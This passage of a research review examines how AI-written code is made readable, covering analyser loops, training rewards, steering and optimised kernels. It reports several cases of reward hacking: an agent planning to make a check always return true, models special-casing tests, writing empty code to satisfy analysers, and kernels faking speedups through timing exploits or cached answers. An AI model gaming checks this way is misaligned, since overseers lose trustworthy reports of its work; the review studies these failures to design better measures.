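| Reviewer agent | 17.80 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
| Style guides and examples | 17.32 | 7.66 | 4.52 |
| Analyser loop | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
| Best-of-4 | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 |

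The analyser loop removed nearly two thirds of the issues but left complexity almost unchanged. Compared with a single attempt, it produced 13.6 fewer issues per thousand lines and scored 0.23 points higher with the judge. Best-of-4 produced only 6.1 fewer issues per thousand lines but scored 0.43 points higher.

Both methods use the same analysers, but best-of-4 chooses among solutions that the model wrote without seeing any findings. Few findings in such code may be a sign of general care. The loop edits the code to remove findings, so a low count can stop being a sign of that care. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it.

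The judge scored best-of-4 higher than the loop on all four models. Claude Opus 5.5 was itself the judge, so Kadam also had GPT-6.1 Sol score the code, and its scores were clearly higher for best-of-4 on three of the four. The case against the loop is weaker when the alternative is a single attempt, since the first judge rated the loop's code higher than the single attempt's on three models.

The other techniques did little better against best-of-*n*. Planning and the reviewer agent each produced clearly lower complexity on two of the four models, but best-of-4 produced fewer issues than either on every model. Much of these techniques' gain over a single attempt therefore seems to come from the extra model calls.

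### What the human raters found

Kadam rated 440 of the outputs for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale, and a second engineer rated 383 of them. Neither knew which model or technique had produced the code, and their agreement was moderate. Three more engineers rated 114 of the outputs. The four engineers other than Kadam all work at Kadam's company.

No technique differed clearly from best-of-*n* in the human ratings. The differences ranged from −0.19 points for quality instructions to +0.07 for a trained model, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The analyser loop scored 0.14 points lower than best-of-*n*, and the true difference is probably between −0.40 and +0.12. This doesn't establish that the loop makes code worse than best-of-*n* does, but it rules out a large improvement.

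However, Kadam's ratings were much better for code with fewer issues (a correlation of −0.81), which is evidence that the analysers detect something people care about. From this correlation alone, one would expect the loop to do very well.

The two findings are compatible because the correlation covers outputs from four models of very different ability, and stronger models write code that has fewer issues and is also better in other ways. Removing issues from a given program may therefore not improve it by the same amount. A team can reasonably use issue counts to find weak code, but a drop in the count after an agent edits the code is weaker evidence that the agent has fixed it.

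### Models trained on analyser findings

Kadam also trained the two Gemma models in three ways. The first used solutions that passed their tests and had no findings. The second used pairs of working solutions and trained the models to prefer the one with fewer findings. The third was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for code that passed its tests without findings. Kadam then applied best-of-4 to the trained models as well.

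| Technique | 31B: issues | 31B: complexity | 31B: judge | 26B: issues | 26B: complexity | 26B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 | 28.89 | 9.69 | 3.96 |
| Analyser loop | 10.19 | 9.01 | 3.94 | 10.80 | 9.44 | 3.84 |
| Best-of-4 | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 | 20.65 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| Clean solutions | 16.73 | 8.46 | 4.54 | 18.08 | 9.61 | 4.37 |
| Preferred pairs | 15.08 | 8.73 | 4.51 | 16.68 | 9.71 | 4.19 |
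| Reinforcement learning | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 | 13.96 | 9.37 | 4.44 |

Training reduced issues more than best-of-4 alone, and reinforcement learning reduced them most. Changes in complexity relative to best-of-4 were too small to be clear. The judge's scores hardly changed on the 31B model, while reinforcement learning raised them by a modest 0.17 points on the 26B model. Training may therefore have fewer side effects than the loop, but most of its benefit also appears only in the analysers' own counts.

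A final test compared 66 published techniques with best-of-*n* on the 31B model. Only one, CodeChain, did clearly better on its main target, and 22 did clearly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in that many comparisons.

Kadam's quality scores also include programs that don't work, so short, broken code could raise a technique's score. Most of the tasks were single Python functions, and nobody had to answer questions about the code or change it.

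### When two metrics disagree

The same code can score well on one readability metric and badly on another, even when nobody has optimised for either. In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) had AI systems solve programming problems, then changed the requirements and asked a model to adapt the code. The held-out measure was the share of problems the model solved after the change. The table compares three systems built on GPT-4o-mini with the plain model on two sets of contest problems.

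| System | Problems | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Solved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | CodeContests | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% |
| AgentCoder | CodeContests | 62.5 | 7.28 | 18.2% |
| MapCoder | CodeContests | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% |
| MaintainCoder | CodeContests | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | xCodeEval | 56.1 | 6.44 | 23.4% |
| AgentCoder | xCodeEval | 60.9 | 8.34 | 18.0% |
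| MapCoder | xCodeEval | 63.6 | 8.15 | 15.6% |
| MaintainCoder | xCodeEval | 60.5 | 2.72 | 27.3% |

On CodeContests, MapCoder's code scores better than the plain model's on the Maintainability Index but worse on cyclomatic complexity. This can happen because the index gives complexity so little weight that the increase of 1.26 lowers the score by only about 0.3 points.

The held-out measure doesn't fully support either metric. After the change, MapCoder did slightly better than the plain model on CodeContests but much worse on xCodeEval, although its index was higher on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that such metrics don't reflect maintainability. Their table supports cyclomatic complexity more than that conclusion suggests, because MaintainCoder, their own system, had by far the lowest complexity and also the best results after the change.

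MaintainCoder also solved more of the original problems and could debug its code against a sample test. This may explain part of its advantage, because code that works to begin with is easier to adapt. A model made all the changes, so the results don't show how hard they would be for people.

### Deliberate gaming and ordinary over-fitting

Researchers often use "gaming" to mean both ordinary over-fitting and deliberate gaming. In over-fitting, a process keeps whatever scores well, and some of what it keeps is useless or harmful apart from its effect on the score. Best-of-*n* sampling can over-fit even when the model has no information about the metric. In deliberate gaming, the model makes a change to raise the score despite having information that the change defeats the metric's purpose.

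The finished code usually doesn't show why an agent wrote it that way. The agent could have split the invoice function because it was sincerely applying the advice in *Clean Code* or because it was looking for the easiest way past the gate. Archibald and Thijssen describe their agents as gaming the similarity score, but the agents had instructions to raise it and did so.

The same doubt applies to Kadam's example from a study of CORE, a system that fixes the problems an analyser finds. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the analyser CodeQL. The model may have had no information about what else the reviewers wanted.

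A record of the model's reasoning gives better evidence of its intent. Kadam cites *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in which an agent in training planned to get past its tests by making a checking function always return true.

If an agent splits functions because it misunderstands the aim, a better lint message may be enough. Böckeler's agent, for example, suggested good refactorings when she questioned a raised threshold. Clearer instructions may not help if the agent is looking for loopholes, and closing one loophole may only lead it to another.

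### Testing the remedies

**Held-out measures** detect both problems, since they don't depend on the agent's intentions. In Kadam's experiment, the analyser loop would have been the clear winner on issue counts alone, but the held-out measures removed its lead. A held-out measure has to be different enough from the target, though. SonarQube imports Pylint's findings, so its counts aren't independent of the loop. Average complexity per function would be a poor check on the invoice split, which lowers that average from 6 to 2. A measure is also no longer held out once the team starts using it to choose prompts or models.

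**Several measures at once** help only if they don't share a weakness. Archibald and Thijssen replaced their single target with

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × idiom)

Familiarity is higher when the code is predictable to a language model. Simplicity combines cyclomatic complexity, nesting and length, and idiom is higher when names and types are clear. The gate is 1 if the compiled code is at least 85% similar to the original and 0.1 otherwise. The researchers designed the score assuming that models will eventually learn how it works.

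An agent can raise the simplicity score by splitting a function, because all three of the score's inputs fall. By the paper's formula, the original invoice function would score 0.78, and the two halves 0.91 and 0.85. The paper nevertheless describes simplicity as hard to game, on the grounds that lowering complexity takes real refactoring. The similarity gate might still block the split, since it compares the structure of individual functions, but most teams have no original machine code to compare with.

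A measure that moves in the opposite direction is more useful. The split lowers the invoice code's total cognitive complexity from 6 to 4 but raises its total cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 5, so a ratchet on total cyclomatic complexity would catch it. The team should also give each measure its own limit, because in a combined score like the Maintainability Index, a large gain from comments can hide losses in all the other components. Archibald and Thijssen avoid one such problem by removing comments before they measure familiarity.

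**Test gates** stop the crudest tricks, because an empty program fails its tests. They don't catch the invoice split, which passes every test the original passes. They also don't fully protect correctness if the agent can see the tests. Kadam's loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests, yet the share of Claude Opus 5.5's programs that passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+ fell from 96.4% to 90.2%.

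That drop may overstate the danger, since HumanEval+ is an old benchmark that models have probably seen in training. On contest problems published after the models' training, the loop made no clear difference, but on DeepSWE, which uses larger tasks in whole projects, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 75.2% to 66.2%. Models can also optimise for the visible tests. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to catch models that write special cases for the tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

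**Human comprehension checks** are the only remedy that measures what the team wants. To test its budget of 4, a team could give some reviewers the original invoice function and others the split version, ask both groups what happens to an invoice that is overdue but paid, and compare how quickly and accurately they answer. Asking reviewers which version they prefer would be quicker but can be misleading, as the novices in the extraction study show.

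Da Costa and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 26 participants to detect even a large effect. That is too many to recruit for a single pull request, but a company could recruit that many before imposing one limit on hundreds of projects.

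## Can models be trained to write readable code?

Prompts and merge gates act on one task at a time, whereas training changes the model itself, so it might write clearer code without instructions. Training requires a signal of which code is more readable, and researchers have supplied one in four main ways.

| Route | What the computer calculates | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered or rewritten training data | Which files to keep, or a cleaner version of each | The description of good code given to the model that filters or rewrites |
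| Preference pairs | A score that ranks the better of two versions higher | People's choices, or a model's imitation of them |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each program the model writes | The choice of rules and their weights, or the judge's instructions |
| Steering | A direction in the model's internal activations | The choice of example pairs |

### Filtered and rewritten training data

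Kadam describes how researchers chose the training data for phi-1, a small model from 2023. GPT-4 rated the "educational value" of about 100,000 files, and a classifier trained on these ratings filtered the rest. After training on the selected code and on textbooks written by GPT-3.5, phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems.

*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite Python code in a uniform style and structure. Models trained on the rewritten code did better on coding benchmarks for the same amount of computing.

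Both results are about correctness. A model trained on tidy code will probably write tidier code, but Kadam notes that the developers of large training sets filter for properties like readability and then report only whether the trained models' code works.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two versions of some code and a label for the better one. Developers can train a model on such pairs directly, or use them to train a reward model, which scores new code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, collected more than 350,000 pairs covering readability and four other qualities, many of them from old changes on GitHub:

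1. A classifier searches for commits that change one file and seem to improve the quality in question.
2. The pipeline keeps commits that a project merged and didn't later reverse.
3. Several language models discard commits with more than one purpose or no clear one.
4. A language model writes a request that the code could be answering.
5. The new version becomes the preferred answer and the old version the rejected one.

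The reward model gives each version a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the labels using

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the new version scores 3 and the old one 1, the probability is 0.88. If they score the same, it is 0.5.

Paul and colleagues tested their reward models and many existing ones on about 1,500 readability pairs. The table shows how often four of them gave the preferred version the higher score.

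| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Readability pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 46.4% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 25.0% |

AceCodeRM, which was trained to recognise working code, did no better than chance at judging readability. R3 writes an assessment before it gives a score. Paul and colleagues think models like R3 perform worse because their scores are too coarse, which matters when two versions of the code differ only slightly.

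The human judgement comes from the people who wrote and merged each change. They accepted it, but they may not have compared the two versions for readability, and nobody measured how well readers understood either one. More than 90% of the readability test pairs also came from the same kind of pipeline as the training pairs. The 87.6% result therefore mostly shows that the reward model can recognise what developers call a style improvement.

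Many readability improvements change only a few tokens, such as one misleading name, so a training signal spread over the whole program dilutes the difference. Kadam describes the same problem in security training, where a safe program and an unsafe one may differ by a single function call. Some security researchers therefore train only on the tokens that changed. This might also help with names, though a name's accuracy depends on code that didn't change.

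### Rewards from analysers and judges

In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, other software scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in more than 50 papers into three families. Some come from tools such as compilers and tests, some compare the code with a known solution, and some come from a learned evaluator, such as a reward model. Unlike a tool's score, a learned evaluator's score for the same code can change when its developers update it.

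An LLM judge can supply rewards or label preference pairs. Kadam points out that one such project, CodeUltraFeedback, is circular because GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the trained model. A model can also learn to exploit its judge's biases. Older judges accepted more programs when a comment contained the words "correct code", so a model trained against one could learn to add such comments.

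### REAL

The clearest attempt to train for maintainable code with an analyser is REAL, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, applied to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained separately for security and maintainability. The maintainability training used 2,038 Python problems and worked like this:

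1. The model writes a program for a problem.
2. MyPy, a type checker for Python, examines it. The quality reward is 1 if MyPy finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything.
3. The program runs on the problem's tests. The function reward is the share of tests it passes.
4. The software averages the two rewards. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead.
5. A standard algorithm, PPO, adjusts the model so that programs with higher rewards become more likely.

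MyPy mainly checks for missing type annotations and conflicting types. In one example from the paper, a temperature conversion function declares the temperature as text and then does arithmetic with it. MyPy doesn't check whether names are accurate or whether nesting is deep. In its usual settings, it also accepts a function whose types are all `Any`, even though a reader can't learn from `Any` what type a value has.

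Yao and colleagues then tested the models on 519 other problems. "Clean" means that MyPy found nothing.

| Training | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B: passes tests | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but the prompt asks for maintainable code | 18.9% | 18.9% | 6.0% | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Imitating clean solutions | 22.7% | 74.8% | 18.9% | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
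| Function reward only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality reward only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both rewards (REAL) | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the quality reward did not reduce the 7B model's correctness, and the share of its programs that both worked and were clean rose from about one in eight to more than six in ten.

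In early experiments on security, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty code or only comments, because an analyser finds no faults in them. The table shows a similar result for the smallest model, which satisfied MyPy almost every time but passed the tests on only 4.4% of problems. The 7B model's test pass rate barely fell under the same reward, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

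REAL used the same detector to reward the model and to measure the result, and no people rated the code or worked with it. It therefore shows that a model can be trained to write code that satisfies a type checker, which may help readers to the extent that types help them.

### Why tests don't close every loophole

If an analyser gives each program a quality score from 0 to 1, a developer could compute the reward by averaging this score with the share of tests passed, as REAL does, or by multiplying the two. A third option is a gate, where the quality score counts only if every test passes and the reward is otherwise 0.

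| Program | Quality | Tests passed | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Works, with some warnings | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No warnings, fails one test in ten | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Works and is clear | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Returns stored answers to the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging the scores still gives an empty file 0.50, so a model that can't solve a problem gets the highest reward by writing nothing. Multiplying them removes that reward but still scores a tidy program with a bug above a working one with warnings, and the gate fixes both problems.

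None of the three distinguishes between the last two programs. The split invoice function would also score 1.00 if the complexity budget were the analyser's only rule.

A correctness filter gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard problem fails a test, because all the attempts score 0. Masud and colleagues still recommend using one when tests take little compute to run. They cite Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests.

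### A reward that people's preferences supported

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did ask people about the results. Their analyser combines Pylint, MyPy and other tools that check for complexity, unused code, missing docstrings, security faults and more. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 to 10 depending on severity, and with W as the total weight,

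quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format term checks that the answer contains one proper block of code. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO, the training algorithm, compares each program's reward with the average for that problem, so the model learns from the differences between its attempts.

Taken at face value, these weights can rank broken code above working code. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no findings scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. One that passes every test but has two low-severity findings, each with weight 1, scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.67.

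The training used 200 problems and three small models. Adding the quality term raised the quality score for all three. The average test score rose from 0.57 to 0.69 for Qwen 2.5 3B and hardly changed for Llama 3.2 3B, but fell from 0.31 to 0.22 for OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model.

Evaluators then compared pairs of Qwen's solutions, one from each kind of training, without labels and in random order. They preferred the solution from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is much better evidence than a higher score from the analyser that supplied the reward. But that model's code also worked more often, which may have influenced some choices. Evaluators also only picked the snippet they thought was of higher quality, and didn't have to explain the code, find a bug in it or change it.

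In one published example, the model trained for quality dropped an unused import and added type hints. It also added a check for an empty list. Robeyns and Aitchison count this check as an improvement, although the function would return 0 for an empty list without it.

### Pylint scores as the only reward

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for training diffusion models to write code. These models start with a program whose tokens are all hidden and fill them in over many passes, rather than writing from left to right. The Pylint reward was the tool's score out of 10, divided by 10, and only code that parsed could earn it. The table shows the share of problems that DiffuCoder, one of the models, solved in all three attempts.

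| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Any code at all | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Code that parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to a known solution | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |

A reward for tidy code, as judged by Pylint, produced more working programs than a reward for passing tests. Programs seldom passed the tests in training, so the test reward gave the model little to learn from. Pylint also reports faults such as undefined names, which stop a program from working. However, Pylint may account for little of the large gain on HumanEval, because rewarding the model for writing any code at all achieved most of that gain. On the second model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward's advantage over the test reward was at most two points.

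Training on Pylint alone didn't lead to the collapse that Yao and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that the training was short and penalised the model for moving far from a recent copy of itself.

Combining rewards often made results worse. DiffuCoder scored 10.8% on LiveCodeBench when its reward combined format, parsing, Pylint and tests, compared with 14.9% when the reward used tests alone. The combined reward still rose during training, mostly because the model quickly learned to satisfy the easy parts. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such parts can dominate a combined reward.

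The comparison measured only whether programs worked, not whether they were readable.

### Length bias

Readability rewards can also change how much code a model writes. People and LLM judges often favour the longer of two answers, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias. Kadam cites research on general chatbots in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. In code, this bias could produce extra comments, checks and helper functions.

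By contrast, a reward that subtracts points for each finding favors shorter code, which has fewer places for a fault. In the extreme case, an empty file would lose no points. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained models also wrote shorter code on average, and people preferred their code in the comparison with Qwen, so some pressure toward shorter code may be useful.

Dividing by length brings the first problem back. By default, Pylint divides its findings by the number of statements, so a five-statement program with one minor finding scores 8 out of 10. Adding five harmless statements raises the score to 9.

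Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length bias. Researchers could control for it by comparing solutions of similar length from trained and untrained models, to see whether people still prefer the trained model's code.

### Steering internal activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a property, and push the activations in that direction while the model writes.

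Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, did this for comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity:

1. For each property, they prepare pairs of programs that differ in it, such as one function called `reverse_words` and one called `r_w`.
2. They run both programs through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other.
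3. An algorithm finds one main direction for each property. It keeps the three at right angles to limit interference, since a push towards more comments might otherwise also change the names.
4. While the model is running, the software adds each direction to the activations in certain layers, multiplied by a strength that the user can adjust.

The pairs reflect human judgement, which can be flawed. In the paper's own example, the well-commented version of `reverse_words` has one line of code and a comment that describes the same steps in English. Steering towards such examples would encourage redundant comments.

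Gao and colleagues tested three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, mainly by asking them questions such as whether a program had good names. Steering made the models more likely to give the right answer. It also raised the probability they assigned to the readable version of a program relative to the unreadable one, which is closer to evidence about the code they would write. The researchers measured correctness by having the models pick the working program out of four. Accuracy fell as the steering got stronger, but by less than 1% at the best settings.

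No people judged the code. Picking out a working program is easier than writing one, so the loss may not stay small when the models write code themselves. The adjustable strengths are still attractive, because a novice could ask for more comments and an expert for fewer without needing a separate model for each.

### Training code to be checkable

Another approach rewards solutions that a reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are correct. Some runs reward the prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and others reward it for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, which makes it harder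 to fool, and the process repeats.

People with limited time also checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the deceptive prover's less accurately. Training against a small model therefore made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check, even though the reward didn't depend on people's judgments. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

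The method might work for code, with a small model predicting what a function returns or whether it contains a bug. But models and people misread different code. In the pilot study of atoms of confusion, models had no more trouble with `next++` than with its plain equivalent, so a prover could keep writing `next++` without losing reward.

Later work on code has used compilers and type checkers as the reader. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for each step an agent takes. Leaving out terms for the safety of an edit and for finding the right place in the code, it is

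reward = 0.5 × (errors and warnings before − errors and warnings after)

where 0.5 is the weight in the paper's example. Removing three errors earns 1.5 points. An agent can't profit by creating errors and then fixing them, because it loses as many points as it later gains. It can still earn points by deleting the faulty function or suppressing the message, which is one reason to keep a separate reward for finishing the task, as Zhang intends.

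### Rewarding measured comprehension

No published reward seems to use measurements of how quickly or correctly people understand code. Companies that train the leading models publish little about whether they reward readability, so these experiments on small models may not reflect what those companies do.

Human reading time is an obvious obstacle. If a model made ten attempts at each of REAL's 2,038 training problems and one person spent two minutes reading each program, a single pass would take about 680 hours. Developers could instead collect comprehension data once and train a reward model on it. They could use the same kind of training as Paul and colleagues, but label the version that people understood faster and more accurately as better.

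Such labels would be harder to collect than merged commits. Someone who has worked through one version already knows what the other does, so each version needs its own readers. Readers also differ so much that each pair of versions would need many readers, or a few who had first worked on the same practice tasks so that researchers could adjust for their skill.

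## Must fast low-level code be hard to read?

Renaming a variable usually doesn't affect a program's speed. But the speed of low-level code depends on details that a clear program leaves out, such as the order in which it reads memory. A programmer who needs the speed has to write those details into the code, where they can make the calculation hard to follow.

This question matters a lot for kernels and assembly, two kinds of low-level code that AI systems now write. Kernels are small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Assembly is the text form of a processor's instructions.

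### Multiplying matrices with three loops or six

Suppose a C program multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. Each entry in C combines a row of A with a column of B. If C starts as all zeros, three loops are enough:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
        for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
            C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j];
```

With 1,000 rows and columns and eight bytes per number, B takes up 8 MB. A processor works fastest on numbers in its cache, a small store beside its arithmetic units, and the fastest part of the cache may hold only 32 KB. These loops go through all of B for every row of C, so the processor may have to fetch each number in B up to 1,000 times.

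Tiling reduces this by working on small square blocks that fit in the cache together:

```c
#define T 32   // three 32 x 32 tiles take up 24 KB of cache

for (int ii = 0; ii < n; ii += T)          // choose 32 rows of C
  for (int jj = 0; jj < n; jj += T)        // choose 32 columns of C
    for (int kk = 0; kk < n; kk += T)      // choose matching tiles of A and B
      for (int i = ii; i < min(ii + T, n); i++)      // the old loops, kept
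        for (int j = jj; j < min(jj + T, n); j++)    // inside one tile; min
          for (int k = kk; k < min(kk + T, n); k++)  // stops at the last row
            C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j];  // unchanged
```

The processor now uses each tile of B to compute 32 rows of C at a time, so it fetches each number in B about 32 times instead of 1,000.

The line that does the calculation is the same in both versions, but in the second a reader also has to check that six loops cover every combination of `i`, `j` and `k` exactly once. Cyclomatic complexity rises from 4 to 7 and cognitive complexity from 6 to 21. The number 32 suits one size of cache, and a different number may be faster on another chip.

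Other techniques also add detail to the code. Vector instructions process several numbers at once, perhaps eight, so the program needs extra code for any left over at the end. Unrolling a loop means writing out its body several times so that the processor checks less often whether the loop has finished. A programmer may also store B column by column because the processor reads it in that order, but then the indices no longer match the textbook formula. Bit tricks replace ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. For example, `(x & (x - 1)) == 0` tests whether a positive whole number is a power of two.

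Faster code can also be shorter. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) includes a C function that uses a loop to count the 1s in a number's binary form. The compiler GCC kept the loop, but Claude Opus 4 replaced it with `popcnt`, a processor instruction that does the same count. Anyone who knows the instruction will find the faster version easier to read.

### AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev treated assembly programming as a game. Mankowitz and Michi explain in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (2023) that each move added one instruction to a program, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. The system checked a routine for sorting three items by running it on every combination of three elements.

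The resulting routines made a widely used C++ sorting library up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The team translated them from assembly into C++ to make them easier for people to use, but the announcement doesn't mention any test of whether programmers could understand them.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, is one of a family of evolutionary searches, which generate many variants of a program, score them automatically and build on the best. Kadam warns that such a search inherits the weaknesses of its scoring, and timing is a noisy score. In one set of measurements Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% between runs, while the number of instructions the processor carried out varied by only 0.03%. A search that keeps the fastest of many versions will therefore keep some that only happened to run fast when they were timed.

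Counting instructions avoids most of the noise but misses some real improvements. Tiling, for example, adds instructions but saves time by using the cache better. In Kadam's retests of published techniques for speeding up code, about half the cases ran faster without using fewer instructions, and those speedups could be noise or real gains.

Kadam's October 2026 review found no study that scored evolved code for readability or maintainability.

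### Training models on measured speed

Training a model for speed works much like training it with a readability reward, except that the software times each program. Raw running time makes a poor reward, because saving a second means little on one task and a lot on another. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, instead compared each program with a simple baseline and an expert's version:

speed score = (baseline time − program's time) ÷ (baseline time − expert's time)

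The reward depends on speed and correctness, not readability. The speed score is the time the model's program saves over the baseline, divided by the time the expert's program saves. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the model's 4, the score is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The score is limited to between 0 and 1. A program gets an extra 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for at least matching the expert. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer gets 0.10 in total, and every correct program gets at least 0.15.

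This training raised the share of Qwen3-32B's programs that ran correctly from 11.1% to 54.6%. The average speed score across all test problems rose from 0.08 to 0.39, with failed programs counted as zero.

Wei and colleagues used a simpler reward to train a small model, SuperCoder, to improve assembly that GCC had already optimised at its highest standard setting. The reward was zero if a program failed any test, and otherwise equalled its speedup over GCC's version. On 200 programs, SuperCoder passed all the tests 95% of the time and achieved an average speedup of 1.46 times. Without GCC's assembly as a starting point, it couldn't produce any code that compiled.

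The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in these programs, but there were only about nine tests per program. They also couldn't detect one side effect that Wei and colleagues found in the code from Claude Opus 4. In roughly a quarter of its working programs, the model had removed the stack canary, a value that lets the program detect, before a function returns, whether input has overflowed its space in memory. Removing it saves time and doesn't change how the program handles ordinary inputs, but it makes some attacks easier. Wei and colleagues didn't assess readability, and their prompt told the models not to write comments.

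On GPUs, *CUDA-L2* (2025) reports kernels for multiplying matrices that are 11.4% faster than NVIDIA's tuned library across 1,000 configurations. *CuTeGen* (2026) describes an agent whose kernels averaged 1.71 times the speed of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, on 209 tasks. But when Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for this work in *Dr. Kernel*, only 31.6% of its kernels on one set of problems were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

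### What speed did to the complexity of Java programs

Of the studies in Kadam's review that improve efficiency by feeding tool results back to a model, only *SysLLMatic* (2025) also checked maintainability. Its language models read measurements of where a program spends its time, choose from a catalogue of known optimisations and rewrite the slow parts. The researchers applied it to five Java applications of 8,000 to 400,000 lines each.

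| Application | Change in cyclomatic complexity per function | Change in functions per file |
|---|---|---|
| BioJava | +2.05% | +8.88% |
| Fop | +1.72% | +1.84% |
| PMD | −0.95% | +1.47% |
| GraphChi | +21.05% | +10.81% |
| ZXing | +3.42% | +3.88% |

BioJava ran 3.6 times as fast, mainly because the new version spread its work over several processor cores, but its cyclomatic complexity barely rose. None of the other four got as much as 10% faster. But parallel code can be hard to follow for reasons that cyclomatic complexity doesn't capture, and nobody tested whether people understood the new versions.

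Ordinary compiler settings beat the language models on three of the five applications without changing any source code, although they slowed the other two. Those settings are therefore worth trying before accepting code that is harder to read.

### Fast kernels that exploited the benchmark

Some very large reported speedups came from exploiting a flaw in how kernels were timed. A GPU can process several queues of tasks, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems, recorded start and end times only on the main stream. If a kernel put its work on another stream, the timer could stop before the work had finished. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels from an early training run did this, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18x.

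*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counted such exploits across all the kernels that agents submitted to it. It rejected 589 of them, or 14.5%. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Putting work on a stream that the timer didn't cover | 100 |
| Storing the right answer during the correctness check and reusing it | 67 |

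Some AI models work well with lower precision, so using it isn't always cheating. But the person using the kernel should make that choice, and a speedup measured against more precise code is misleading. *CuTeGen* found lower precision in 24% of the cases where a rival tool, CudaForge, reported a speedup.

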